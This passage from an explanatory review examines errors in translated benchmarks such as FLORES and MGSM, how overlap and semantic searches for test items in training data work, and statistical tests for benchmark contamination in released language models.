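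Some sentences were hard to translate. The Jinghpaw speaker knew of no accepted term for a "pit stop" in motor racing, or for spring, since the region doesn't have four seasons.

Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, reviewed much more of the text. Native-speaker volunteers went through the public sentences and rewrote those that needed it.

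| Language | Corrected in the development part (997 sentences) | Corrected in the test part (1,012 sentences) |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 632 (63.4%) | 70 (6.9%) |
| Zulu | 190 (19.1%) | 226 (22.3%) |
| Northern Sotho | 67 (6.7%) | 62 (6.1%) |
| Xitsonga | no corrections reported | 83 (8.2%) |

The two Hausa figures are surprisingly far apart. The two parts may have had different translators, or the volunteers may have been less thorough with the second. The team suspects that much of the Hausa text was machine-translated, because it was often incoherent and several wrong word choices matched those of Google Translate. The text had few exact matches with Google Translate's output, but the service may have changed since. In one sentence, the name of the American organisation Planned Parenthood was translated as "planned parents".

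Abdulmumin and colleagues also list problems that users had reported online. The versions in four Arabic dialects were almost the same as the Standard Arabic one, and some of the Cantonese text was really Mandarin.

### How wrong references change a score

Translation scores usually depend on how closely a system's output matches the reference. BLEU, the most common measure, counts shared sequences of one to four words and runs from 0 to 100. A wrong reference therefore tends to lower the score of a system that translates correctly, and it can raise the score of one that makes the same mistake. If the Hausa references did come from machine translation, systems that translate in a similar way have an advantage. With the faulty dialect references, a system could score well in Moroccan Arabic by producing Standard Arabic.

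The two teams that inspected FLORES didn't test existing systems on the corrected sentences, so the size of these effects is unknown. Taguchi and colleagues did compare how several translation models ranked on FLORES+ and on other Jinghpaw tests. They further trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model on Jinghpaw stories and dictionary examples. The table gives BLEU scores for translation into English.

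| Model | FLORES+ | Stories | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.95 | 2.29 | 16.66 |
| Trained further on stories and dictionary | 5.41 | 12.95 | 23.49 |

The original model scores far better than the model with extra training on FLORES+ and clearly worse on the other two tests. Someone who had only FLORES+ would conclude that the extra training had done harm. Errors in FLORES+ may not be the cause of the wrong ranking, because the extra training text came from the same collection as the test stories, while FLORES+ covers news and travel. That difference in subject matter could produce the same pattern even if the reference translations had no errors.

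In another experiment in the same paper, Taguchi and colleagues copied only the names from each English sentence and submitted them as the translation, followed by 50 filler words to avoid a penalty for short output. The average BLEU score was 0.29 out of 100. They call this non-trivial, but such a small score is weaker evidence than that description suggests, although the filler words also lowered it.

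Even professional reference translations can become too weak to evaluate translation systems. *REBEAL* (2026) reports that in translation contests, annotators marked at least one error in 18.6% to 86.7% of reference segments, depending on the language pair. In 2022 and 2023, people ranked the human reference above every system in five of six language pairs. In the 2024 contests, the references came second, sixth, eighth and ninth. If a system translates better than the reference, output that matches the reference more closely may be a worse translation.

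Researchers still build on FLORES+. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) uses 1,212 of its English–Greek pairs as correct translations and adds deliberate errors to make 1,850 test examples. If one of the original translations is wrong, any example made from it compares two wrong translations.

### Repairing a maths benchmark

MGSM consists of 250 school maths problems that professionals translated from English into ten languages. Researchers have measured models' scores on it before and after a repair. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) noticed that strong models did worse in other languages than in English, and often worse in French than in Swahili. GPT-5, for example, scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. They thought it unlikely that the model was worse at French than at Swahili, so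 they looked at the questions.

Some translations had changed the problem. One English question asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, but the German version asks how many are. In another, an orange costs "5 less" than a watermelon in English and "5 times less" in German. Some of the English questions had faults too. One is about a man called Kim but ends by asking how much profit Lucas will make. The team changed 22 of the 250 English questions (8.8%), mostly to remove ambiguity.

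Much of the French gap came from a commonly used scoring script, not from translation. The script deleted commas from answers and treated full stops as decimal points, as in English. French and German often use the comma as the decimal mark and the full stop to separate thousands, so the script read a correct answer of "2.000" (two thousand) as 2, and "18,00" (eighteen) as 1800. The team wrote a new script that handles these formats and converts Bengali numerals, then tested each repair separately.

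| Model and language | Original | New script only | Corrected questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6 | 97.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| GPT-5, French | 80.0 | 90.0 | 88.0 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5, Japanese | 91.2 | 91.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2 | 86.4 | 44.0 | 91.2 |
| GPT OSS 20B, Swahili | 75.6 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 81.2 |

Repairing the script and the questions shrank the gap between GPT-5's English and French scores from 17.6 points to 1.2, a difference of three questions. The two repairs contributed about equally in French. In Japanese, the whole gain came from repairing the questions, while Gemma's low score in Bengali was almost entirely due to the script. The repairs also changed comparisons between models. In French, DeepSeek V3's lead over GPT-5 fell from 11.2 points to 0.4.

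Repairing the questions probably makes the remaining gaps look too small. When most of the strong models got a translated question wrong, the team re-examined it and had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate it again. If models still couldn't solve it, the team repeated the process or reworded the question. This could make a question easier even if it was correct but hard in French, and an error that made a question easier would go undetected. The method also missed a case where "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", because most models guessed what was meant. The new script doesn't have this problem, since it only changes how the answers are read.

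Some differences between languages remained after both repairs. GPT OSS 20B, a smaller model, still scored 18.4 points lower in Swahili than in English. Peter and colleagues note that contamination could also widen such gaps if models have trained on more of the English questions than the translated ones.

Scores may be close to correct even when a benchmark needs many corrections. *SEATauBench* (2026) is a translation into five Asian languages of a benchmark in which AI agents use software tools to handle customer requests. Reviewers approved 2,894 corrections to the translations, but these went into a separate release, and the reported results come from the uncorrected version. To see whether bad translations had made tasks impossible, the researchers checked what share of tasks at least one of three models solved in at least one of three attempts. In the retail part, the share was 95.6%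 in English and 82.5% to 91.2% in the other languages. They then looked at 16 tasks that models had solved in English but not in another language. In most of these, the models had failed to complete all the steps, although translation errors may have contributed.

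## Searches of training data for test items

Researchers can judge whether a benchmark's items are sound by reading them, but to check whether a model has trained on them, they can search its training data, if it is available. Developers search the data before training to delete any matches, and outside researchers search it for the few models whose training data is public. Removing matches from either the corpus or the benchmark is called decontamination.

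### How an overlap search works

A corpus may have billions of documents and a benchmark thousands of items, so comparing every item with every document would take too long. Most searches instead look for shared n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, characters or tokens.

The program first builds an index by converting the test items to lower case, removing punctuation and storing all their n-grams in a lookup table. *MixtureVitae* (2025), which presents an open training corpus, describes extra cleaning at this stage. Its pipeline leaves out common English words, exam instructions and boilerplate, since a phrase like "choose the best answer from the options below" would match thousands of harmless quiz pages. It also discards n-grams that occur in the benchmark's own training split, which developers are free to use.

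The program then reads each training document once and looks up its n-grams in the table. Under the simplest rules, a single match flags a document. The scan in *K2-Horizon* uses a score instead. It starts from a shared run of eight tokens, extends the match token by token, and gives rare n-grams more weight than common ones. Because the index stores the question, answer and passage separately, a page that copies only the question scores lower than one that copies the whole item. Short items must match more closely than long ones. The team removed documents with a score of 0.85 or higher.

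Some developers delete the whole document that contains a match, as in *K2-Horizon*. For GPT-3, OpenAI cut out only the matching passage and some text around it. If a model has already been trained, researchers can drop the matched items from the benchmark and recalculate the score, which takes much less compute than training a new model.

### One question, three rules

Many searches use a rule that OpenAI or Google introduced for one of their models. OpenAI popularized the 13-word match with GPT-3 (2020). For GPT-4 (2023), it removed spaces and symbols, picked three random 50-character strings from each test item, and looked for any of them in the training data. For PaLM (2022), Google counted an item as contaminated if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred somewhere in the training data.

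Suppose a benchmark contains this question:

*A farmer has twelve hens, and each hen lays five eggs a week. How many eggs does the farmer collect in three weeks?*

The Swahili version is:

*Mkulima ana kuku kumi na wawili, na kila kuku hutaga mayai matano kwa wiki. Mkulima hukusanya mayai mangapi katika wiki tatu?*

The table shows the result of indexing the English question when the corpus contains an exact copy, a copy with "per week" instead of "a week", or the Swahili version.

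| Rule | Exact copy | "per week" | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any run of 13 words | found (11 of 11 runs match) | missed (0 of 11) | missed (0 of 11) |
| Any run of 50 letters | found | missed | missed (longest shared run is 3 letters) |
| At least 70% of runs of 8 words | found (16 of 16) | missed (8 of 16) | missed (0 of 16) |

One changed word defeats all three rules. The question has 23 words, so every run of 13 includes the three in the middle, "eggs a week". It has 90 letters, so every run of 50 includes the "a" as well. A single change is less likely to hide a longer item, because some runs fall entirely before or after it. A 13-word rule can't flag very short items such as "Which of these animals lays eggs?", which has six words, and a rule loose enough to flag that question would also flag ordinary pages about animals.

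A search for the English text cannot find the Swahili version, however loose the matching rule, because the two have no words in common. If both versions used numerals, they would share "12", "5" and "3", but these are never next to each other. Someone who has the Swahili benchmark can index it too, which would find copies of that translation but usually not a page where another translator has worded the same question differently.

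Searches that match runs of words need a different method for scripts without spaces. A Chinese version of the question might read 一个农夫有十二只母鸡，每只母鸡每周下五个蛋。农夫三周能收集多少个鸡蛋？ A program that splits text at spaces and punctuation would find only three "words" in it, so the question could never produce a run of 13 words. Counting characters works better, but the length limits have to change. This question has 32 characters, compared with 90 letters in English, so a run of 50 characters would be longer than the whole item.

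Developers can also use segmentation software, which estimates where words end, or the model's own tokens. But the amount of text in a token varies by language. Eight tokens may be a whole clause in English but only a word or two in a language that the tokeniser handles poorly, where searching for eight-token overlaps would produce many false matches.

Spelling differences can also hide copies. The scan in *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model, normalizes spelling variants before comparing token n-grams. According to the paper, the scan still misses translated and paraphrased items.

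### What overlap searches have found

Searches for exact matches usually flag a tiny share of documents, and removing those documents has had little effect on scores. Messmer and colleagues had reason to check for contamination, since their quality classifier might favour pages that quote test items. They applied the 13-word rule to English and French text and trained one-billion-parameter models on 119 billion tokens, with and without the flagged documents. The table shows simple averages of the scores they report for nine tasks in each language.

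| Training text | Documents flagged | Average score before removal | Average score after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, no classifier | 0.16% | 43.1 | 42.8 |
| English, top 10% by classifier | 0.19% | 46.0 | 45.1 |
| French, no classifier | 0.14% | 33.3 | 34.1 |
| French, top 10% by classifier | 0.14% | 34.5 | 34.7 |

The classifier hardly increased the share of flagged pages. Removing those pages lowered the English averages slightly and raised the French ones. Each figure comes from one run, and removing test items is unlikely to make a model better, so the French gains are probably due to chance. The English losses are about the same size, so they may also be due to chance. Scores on individual tasks changed more. On the French version of the reading test Belebele, the score of the model trained without the classifier rose from 34.4 to 37.8 after removal. About half of the 1.0-point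 drop in English came from TriviaQA, where the score fell from 8.2 to 3.8.

Kim and colleagues removed matched test items instead of documents. They searched samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora for 303,139 items from 12 English benchmarks. Nine of the benchmarks had matches for fewer than 0.3% of their items in every sample. For the models trained on FineWeb-Edu, the team dropped 163 matched items and recalculated the scores. The advantage of their word-frequency filter over random selection rose from 2.05 to 2.10 points for the larger model and from 2.86 to 2.88 for the smaller one, so matched items don't explain the advantage.

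*K2-Horizon* scanned all of its training data against 208 benchmarks, but removed documents only for the 18 on which it reports results. The highest rate in any dataset was 0.026% of documents. By the time of the report, 88,625 documents had been removed and two more datasets were in progress. MMLU and its harder successor MMLU-Pro accounted for 85% of the matches. All 18 benchmarks are in English or test programming.

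According to the paper, the scan can't find paraphrased or translated test items. The training data covers 17 languages besides English and includes question-answer pairs that another developer generated from English web pages and then translated. If one of those English pages quoted a test question, a translated pair might repeat it, and the scan would miss it.

The share of flagged documents depends on the corpus, the rule used to flag them, and the choice of benchmarks. *FLUX* (2026) reports 243 matches among about 62 million documents, or 0.0004%, for nine English benchmarks. That rate is about 400 times lower than the one Messmer and colleagues found in English, but this does not necessarily mean that the corpus is 400 times cleaner.

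A test can be badly contaminated even if only a small share of documents is flagged. If a corpus of a billion documents contained every question of a 1,000-item benchmark, each on its own page, only 0.0001% of the documents would be flagged. One page can also contain many questions, and the 243 documents in *FLUX* matched 517 test items. The share of test items found is therefore more informative than the share of documents flagged, but few papers report it.

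Searches in other languages work better when the tests were written in those languages. *Benchmark Data Contamination in Underrepresented Languages* (Vilar, Maia and colleagues, 2026) studied four benchmarks in Brazilian Portuguese: BLUEX, ENEM Challenge, OAB Exams and HealthQA-BR. These draw on real exams for university entrance, the legal profession and health workers, and past papers for such exams are easy to find online. The team searched training corpora with a 50-character rule and also questioned the models directly using TS-Guessing. They report consistent evidence of contamination, and say that models with stronger memorisation and retrieval tend to have inflated scores. That association is hard to interpret by itself, because a model that remembers more facts should do better on exams even if it never trained on the questions.

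### Searching before translation

Developers who translate a corpus themselves can still run an overlap search on the original text. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a corpus made by machine-translating about 155 million English web documents into 36 languages. If one of those documents includes an English test question, the corpus may contain the question in all 36 languages, and a search in Danish or Maltese would probably miss it.

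The team searched the English documents for runs of 8 to 13 words or tokens shared with 32 benchmarks and flagged 34,969 documents, about 0.02% of the total. The paper gives the figure as 0.0002%, apparently because someone added a percent sign to a proportion. Two thirds of the flagged documents matched BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, so many of them may simply contain the same Wikipedia text. There were 513 matches for Belebele and 51 for FLORES-200.

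The rule also ignored any n-gram that occurred ten or more times in the corpus. This avoids false alarms from common phrases, but it could miss a test question copied onto many pages.

To measure the effect of the flagged documents, Idahl and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on the English text with and without them. Scores on five English tests were nearly the same in both cases throughout training. The team judged the risk low and released the translated corpus without removing anything.

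They also say that the experiment rules out contamination in the English source as the reason models trained on the translations did well. Those models scored about 15% higher, in relative terms, than models trained on ordinary web text in the same five languages. But the experiment used English text and English tests, so it doesn't measure how translated test items affect a score in Danish. Contamination is still unlikely to explain the whole lead because the search found so few matches, although it would have missed reworded questions. Anyone who is worried can remove the affected translations, because each one keeps the identifier of its English source.

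Similarity of content may explain part of the lead. The team used embeddings, lists of numbers that a neural network computes for texts so that similar meanings get similar lists. For each test item, they found the 20 nearest documents in a pool of translated and ordinary web text. If both sources covered the subject equally well, about half of the 20 would be translations. Translations made up 82% of the nearest documents for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and 53% for HellaSwag. These shares don't show how many of the documents contain the same question as the test item, because a nearby document may only be about the same subject.

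### Searching by meaning

A program can find reworded or translated test items by using embeddings to shortlist similar texts and then asking a language model whether each pair poses the same task. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes such a search, which also looks for verbatim copies. The developers checked the data used after pretraining against 30 benchmarks and removed 20,671 examples, which made up about 0.09% of the data but matched 6.0% of the benchmark questions. The method is meant to catch translations, but its success would depend on how well the embedding model and the language model handle the language.

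The most detailed study is *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026). They looked for semantic duplicates, meaning training items that teach enough to solve a test item, even if the wording and setting differ. The study covers English and programming tasks and includes no translated items.

The team searched the published training data of Olmo 3. They computed embeddings for a 1% sample of the pretraining data and for all the data used afterwards, about 260 gigabytes of text. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short beginner tasks in Python) and CodeForces (competition problems), they took up to 100 of the closest matches from each of five training datasets. A Gemini model judged each pair of problem and match, and a stronger Gemini model rechecked the pairs that the first had accepted.

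Every MBPP problem and 76% of the CodeForces problems had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data. In one example, the test problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training document contains a function that does the same thing with different code.

The figure for MBPP is convincing, since the closest match for 90% of the problems was a duplicate. It's also not very surprising, because any large collection of Python code would contain solutions to common beginner tasks even if nobody had ever published MBPP. Many of these duplicates are therefore not leaks by Angulo and colleagues' test.

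The CodeForces figure is less certain. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of problems, and the share with a duplicate rose to 76% when the search included the 100 closest matches. The more pairs the judges check, the more chances they have to accept a wrong one. If they wrongly accepted 1% of pairs, a problem with no duplicates would appear to have one 63% of the time after 100 checks.

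The team checked the judge against their own labels for 190 pairs. It had accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs they considered non-duplicates, although the second model should remove some of these errors. The judge also missed up to 30% of some kinds of duplicate, and the search covered only a small part of the pretraining data. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore call their figures lower bounds, but any wrongly accepted pairs that remain would inflate those figures.

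The team then applied published decontamination methods to the duplicates they had found. The table shows the share of pairs each method would have removed.

| Method | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| 13-word match (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Procedure used for Olmo 3 | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| Procedure used for Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| All tested methods combined | 10.9% | 0.6% |

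No single method removed more than about 6.5%. The methods would probably remove more from raw data, since the Olmo team had already removed some of the easier matches when it cleaned the corpus.

That cleaning also missed exact copies. At least 49.5% of the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid problems, appeared word for word in one of the datasets used to train Olmo 3 after pretraining. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during the training stage that used this dataset. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

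To measure how duplicates affect scores, the team split MBPP, ZebraLogic and MuSR each in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with reasoning and answers written by a stronger model, then tested it on the original items from both halves. The duplicates for this experiment were synthetic. For instance, MuSR has murder mysteries that a program generates from a logical outline, so the team wrote new stories from the same or nearly the same outline.

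The table gives percent accuracy on the half whose duplicates were in the fine-tuning data, then on the other half. Ranges cover several ways of making the duplicates.

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | ZebraLogic | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole test) | 66 | 37 | 46 |
| Exact copies | 88 / 87 | 48 / 43 | 63 / 49 |
| Semantic duplicates | 86–88 / 86–88 | 28–39 / 28–37 | 55 / 54 |
| Similar texts that aren't duplicates (whole test) | 65–69 | 23 | 49 |

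On MuSR, semantic duplicates raised Olmo 3's accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, as much as exact copies did. The model can't have memorised answers to the second half, so it must have learned something about how these mysteries work. On TrueDetective, another set of mystery puzzles, Olmo 3's score didn't change. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern "shallow generalization", meaning that the gain extends to new items in the same benchmark but not to related tests. The evidence that it doesn't extend to related tests is weak, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective both before and after training.

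The other benchmarks don't show the same pattern. Semantic duplicates didn't help on new ZebraLogic puzzles, and duplicates made with one method lowered accuracy by more than eight points. On MBPP, semantic duplicates added about seven points on new problems, but they also raised the score on HumanEval, a different programming test, from 55% to 67%. That looks more like ordinary learning than a benchmark-specific gain.

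Fine-tuning on similar texts that weren't duplicates brought little or no gain, and the paper concludes that similar subject matter alone doesn't explain the results. This is a poor comparison for MuSR, because the closest texts in the corpus had a similarity of only about 0.4 out of a maximum of 1, and none resembled a MuSR problem. A fairer comparison would use other murder mysteries with unrelated outlines.

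The team estimated from their search that about four in 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem. To test a more realistic level of contamination, they mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary fine-tuning data at this rate, with four duplicates for each of 125 mysteries among 10,000 examples. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than the same models trained without duplicates. Olmo 3 showed no such gap after five passes, and part of its gap after ten arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse.

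This dose may not be realistic. The rate comes from MBPP, while Olmo 3's data contained no duplicates of MuSR. Because 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, duplicates made up 5% of the training examples. The estimate for MBPP also seems high. If each training example duplicated only one problem, the same rate across all 257 test problems would make MBPP duplicates a tenth of the training data. Many general examples probably count as duplicates of several problems.

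### Why removing copies changes so little

Removing exact matches barely changed average scores, while training on semantic duplicates raised some scores by 10 to 20 points. These results are compatible because Messmer et al. and Idahl et al. removed only matching documents, so any reworded or translated test items remained in both the original and filtered corpora. Their comparisons therefore measure only the effect of literal copies.

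The amount of contamination also differed greatly. In the English and French experiments, about one document in 500 to 700 had a match, often in only part of its text. In the more realistic MuSR experiment, one training example in 20 was a duplicate with a worked answer, and the models trained on each duplicate ten times. Those models also had seven to nine billion parameters, compared with about one billion or fewer in the removal experiments, and larger models generally memorise more.

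Small effects would be hard to detect. Suppose the corpus contains exact copies of 1% of a test's items, and a model that would otherwise get 40% of those items right gets them all right. Its score rises by 0.6 points, a smaller change than removal made to some of the French and English averages.

Literal copies in web text therefore seem to add little to the average scores of small models. A corpus can still be contaminated after a developer has run an overlap search, particularly when the benchmark is a translation. A translated question is a semantic duplicate by Spiesberger and colleagues' definition, and the usual rules can't find it. Measuring how much it raises a score requires experiments with translated items.

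### What developers report

Outsiders can run these searches only on public training data, so for most models outsiders must rely on what the developer reports. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined the technical reports, model cards and blog posts for 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026, 15 with downloadable weights and 8 closed. They found no contamination analysis for 20 of the releases (87%). The three exceptions were Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-OSS, all with downloadable weights.

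The count depends on what qualifies as an analysis. The audit credits Gemma for "quality reweighting", which usually means choosing better training text, not searching for test items. It gives OLMo no credit, although the developers of Olmo 3 have published their decontamination procedure. Anthropic has also described one for Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, in enough detail for Spiesberger and colleagues to reproduce it. But a description of the procedure doesn't show how many test items it found or which scores they might affect. According to Uppadhyay and colleagues, even the developers of the three credited models used techniques designed for English benchmarks, and none examined whether translated test items had reached the training data.

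## Tests for contamination on released models

When a developer keeps the training data secret, outsiders can still test the model. A model that trained on a text may give it a higher probability than similar text, or may recognise its exact wording. Testers can obtain the probability of every token for some models, usually those with downloadable weights, but for others they can only ask questions and read the answers. Either way, they need to know how a model that never trained on the benchmark would respond, and most doubts about these tests concern that comparison.

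### The order test

Suppose someone publishes a thousand Swahili quiz questions in one file, with a question about hens in 17th place and one about rivers in 18th. The order is arbitrary, so a model has no basis for predicting it unless it trained on the file, in which case it may have learned the sequence. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) bases a statistical test on this difference.

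The tester joins the questions into one long text in their published order and adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities, which gives the text's log-likelihood. The tester then shuffles the questions many times and calculates the same figure for each shuffled order. The p-value is

(number of shuffled orders with a higher likelihood + 1) / (number of shuffled orders + 1).

If the published order beats all 99 shuffled orders, p = (0 + 1) / (99 + 1) = 0.01. For a model that never trained on the file, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to come first, so this result would occur by chance one time in a hundred. If four shuffled orders beat the published one, p would be 0.05.

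With 99 shuffles, p cannot fall below 0.01, however well the model has memorized the file. Oren and colleagues therefore also offer a version of the test that splits the file into shards, or groups of neighbouring questions. The tester shuffles the questions within each shard and subtracts the average log-likelihood of the shuffled orders from that of the published order. A t-test checks whether the average difference across shards is above zero. This version can produce very small p-values with few shuffles.

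To see how often a test set must appear in the training data to be detected, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text mixed with ten English test sets, each repeated between one and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. In further runs, detection became reliable at about four copies. Deduplication should reduce identical files to one copy, so the test could easily miss contamination in a deduplicated corpus. It would also miss test questions that reached the corpus one at a time, on separate quiz pages, because the model would never have trained on the published order.

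The test can give false alarms if the published order isn't arbitrary, for instance if the file numbers its questions or groups similar ones together. Any competent model will then assign a higher probability to that order. Oren and colleagues checked for this with negative controls, which are models that can't have trained on the benchmark. One was BioMedLM, which trained only on medical research from PubMed. Another was GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. The test flagged at least one of these two models on 14 of MMLU's 57 subject files, so they dropped those files before testing other models.

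Tests of four public models on eight English benchmarks showed little evidence of contamination. The strongest evidence was for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy (p = 0.001), but this result is borderline after correcting for the number of tests.

### Signs of contamination almost everywhere

Ahuja, Gumma and Sitaram (2024) got a very different result in *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks*, where they applied the sharded test to seven multilingual benchmarks. They tested seven models: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Gemma 2 9B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Aya 23 8B. The benchmarks were FLORES, XL-Sum, XQuAD (questions about paragraphs), XNLI (whether one sentence follows from another), XCOPA, XStoryCloze (choosing the ending of a story) and PAWS-X (whether two sentences mean the same).

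The test flagged 45 of the 49 combinations. The exceptions were Aya 23 on PAWS-X and XCOPA, and both versions of Llama 3.1 on XL-Sum. Only p-values below 0.0013 counted, so a valid test would most likely have flagged none of 49 clean cases. Chance therefore doesn't explain why these models assigned higher probability to the published orders.

The paper attributes this to contamination, but it mentions no negative control. Multilingual sets also look much more contaminated than popular English ones, which is odd, although the English study tested older models.

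Ahuja and colleagues compare their results with those of *MEGAVERSE* (2023), a larger evaluation of multilingual models that included the same test. In *MEGAVERSE*, the test flagged neither XNLI nor XStoryCloze for the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 2, Mistral and the first Gemma. If the arrangement of the items were the only reason for the later flags, the test should have flagged these models too, unless the two studies arranged the items differently. Contamination is therefore more plausible for these two sets than the missing control alone would suggest.

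### How surprising each token is

Other tests try to tell whether a model trained on a particular text. The simplest uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text and is lower when the model gives the text's tokens higher probabilities. Perplexity may be low because the model trained on the text or because the text is simple. "Hens lay eggs" is easy to predict even for a model that never trained on that sentence.

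Min-K%, from *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023), averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text, usually the bottom 20%. It is based on the hypothesis that text outside the training data is more likely to contain a few words to which the model assigns very low probability.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Min-K%++*, refined this by comparing each token with the alternatives. For a token *x* that follows a given context, the score is

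(log *p*(*x*) − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* is the average log-probability of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and *σ* is the standard deviation. The score of the whole text is the average over its lowest-scoring tokens.

Min-K%++ is based on the theory that training tends to make the actual next token more likely than its alternatives. Suppose a model with a vocabulary of ten tokens gives "eggs" a probability of 0.2 after the words "Hens lay". If the other nine tokens share the remaining 0.8 equally, "eggs" is the most likely token and Min-K%++ gives it a score of +2. If one other token has the entire 0.8, "eggs" is much less likely than that token and its score is −2. Min-K% would give "eggs" the same score in both cases because its probability is the same.

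Researchers usually rate these methods by AUROC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it. Guessing gives 50%. The original Min-K% averaged 72%, and Min-K%++ beat it by 6.2 to 10.5 points on a collection called WikiMIA. But according to *Gap-K%* (2026), WikiMIA uses dates to classify Wikipedia pages as training text or not. A method could do well there partly because older and newer events differ in subject matter.

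The results are much weaker when the two groups of text are more alike. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 50% to 55% for Min-K%++ on web pages and medical papers, using models with up to 12 billion parameters. Scores this close to chance provide almost no evidence about whether a model was trained on a particular test question.

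Comparing languages by these scores would be harder still. A model that is weak in Swahili may assign low probability to Swahili text, so a low score doesn't show that a Swahili benchmark was absent from its training data. For comparison, the tester would need similar Swahili questions that the model certainly hasn't trained on.

### Guessing a hidden option

TS-Guessing works without token probabilities. In the version from *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks* (2023), the tester hides one wrong option of a multiple-choice question and asks the model to supply it. For the hen question, the model might be given "goat", "hen" and "cow", with "bat" hidden. Knowing that hens lay eggs gives no particular reason to guess "bat", so an exact match suggests that the model has memorised the question. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large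 Language Models* (2024), OpenAI models supplied the exact wording of more than half of the hidden MMLU options.

A correct guess is stronger evidence of contamination when the missing option is long and unusual than when it is short. If the visible options are 10, 20 and 40, a model may well guess 30 without having seen the question. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tried the method on newly written questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The models guessed far fewer options correctly than on existing benchmarks, but they still got some right, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. The score on new questions of the same kind is therefore a better baseline than zero.

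A looser version also hides a word in the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* tested six models this way on 513 MMLU questions, hiding the longest word that wasn't a stopword. It flagged a question if the model supplied that word, or if the model's guess at a hidden option matched at least half of the words. The paper estimates the chance of guessing the word at about 0.002%, based on vocabulary size, but this is far too low because context helps. In "Which of these animals lays eggs?", the hidden word would be "animals", which many people could guess without having read the question.

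Vilar and colleagues used TS-Guessing on Brazilian exams written in Portuguese. Translated questions are harder to test this way because one English option may have several good translations, and the model has to produce the one in the benchmark.

### STAMP

*STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes STAMP, a test that creates a fair comparison before the benchmark is published. A language model rewords every test item several times. The benchmark's creator publishes one version, chosen at random, and keeps the others private. If a released model later assigns higher probability to the public versions than to the private ones, it has probably trained on them.

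The rewording model also adds a watermark, a slight statistical preference for certain words. Before generating each token, the program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Each version has its own key, so one might read "Which of these animals lays eggs?" and another "Which of the following animals lays eggs?" Readers won't notice the preference, but it gives a model trained on the public version an additional pattern to learn.

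For each item, the tester subtracts the average perplexity of the private versions from the perplexity of the public one. With *n* items, the test statistic is

*t* = (mean difference) / (standard deviation of the differences / √*n*).

A sufficiently negative value counts as evidence of training. Comparing versions of the same item removes much of the variation in difficulty between items, since a question about tax law is harder to predict than a question about hens in every version.

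Rastogi and colleagues continued training a one-billion-parameter model on 6.7 billion tokens that included one copy of each of four English benchmarks. STAMP detected all four, with p-values below 0.001, whereas Min-K%++ and similar scores were close to chance. As a check, the team ran STAMP on the same model with other questions from those benchmarks that had the same watermark but weren't in the training data. It flagged none of them, with p-values between 0.15 and 0.56.

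The method needs several hundred items, access to token probabilities, and an author who prepared the benchmark in advance. According to the paper, the method can't be applied to content that is already public.

### The Data Contamination Quiz

*Data Contamination Quiz* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) tests whether a model can pick out the original wording of a dataset item. The quiz names the dataset and offers the original item, three copies with some words replaced by synonyms, and "none of the provided options". For the hen question, the altered copies might have "creatures" instead of "animals" or "produces" instead of "lays". The quiz also works for closed models because the model only has to answer with a letter.

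Models often favour certain letters whatever the question, so the quiz has two rounds. The first contains four decoys and no original, and shows which positions the model chooses less than 20% of the time. In the second round, the tester puts the originals in each of those positions in turn. The highest recognition rate is the maximum estimate of contamination. The minimum corrects it for how often the model chose the same position in the first round:

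(second-round rate − first-round rate) / (1 − first-round rate).

Suppose a model chooses position B for 10 of 100 questions when all the options are decoys, and for 46 when the original is in position B. The maximum estimate of contamination is 46%, and the minimum is (0.46 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10), or 40%.

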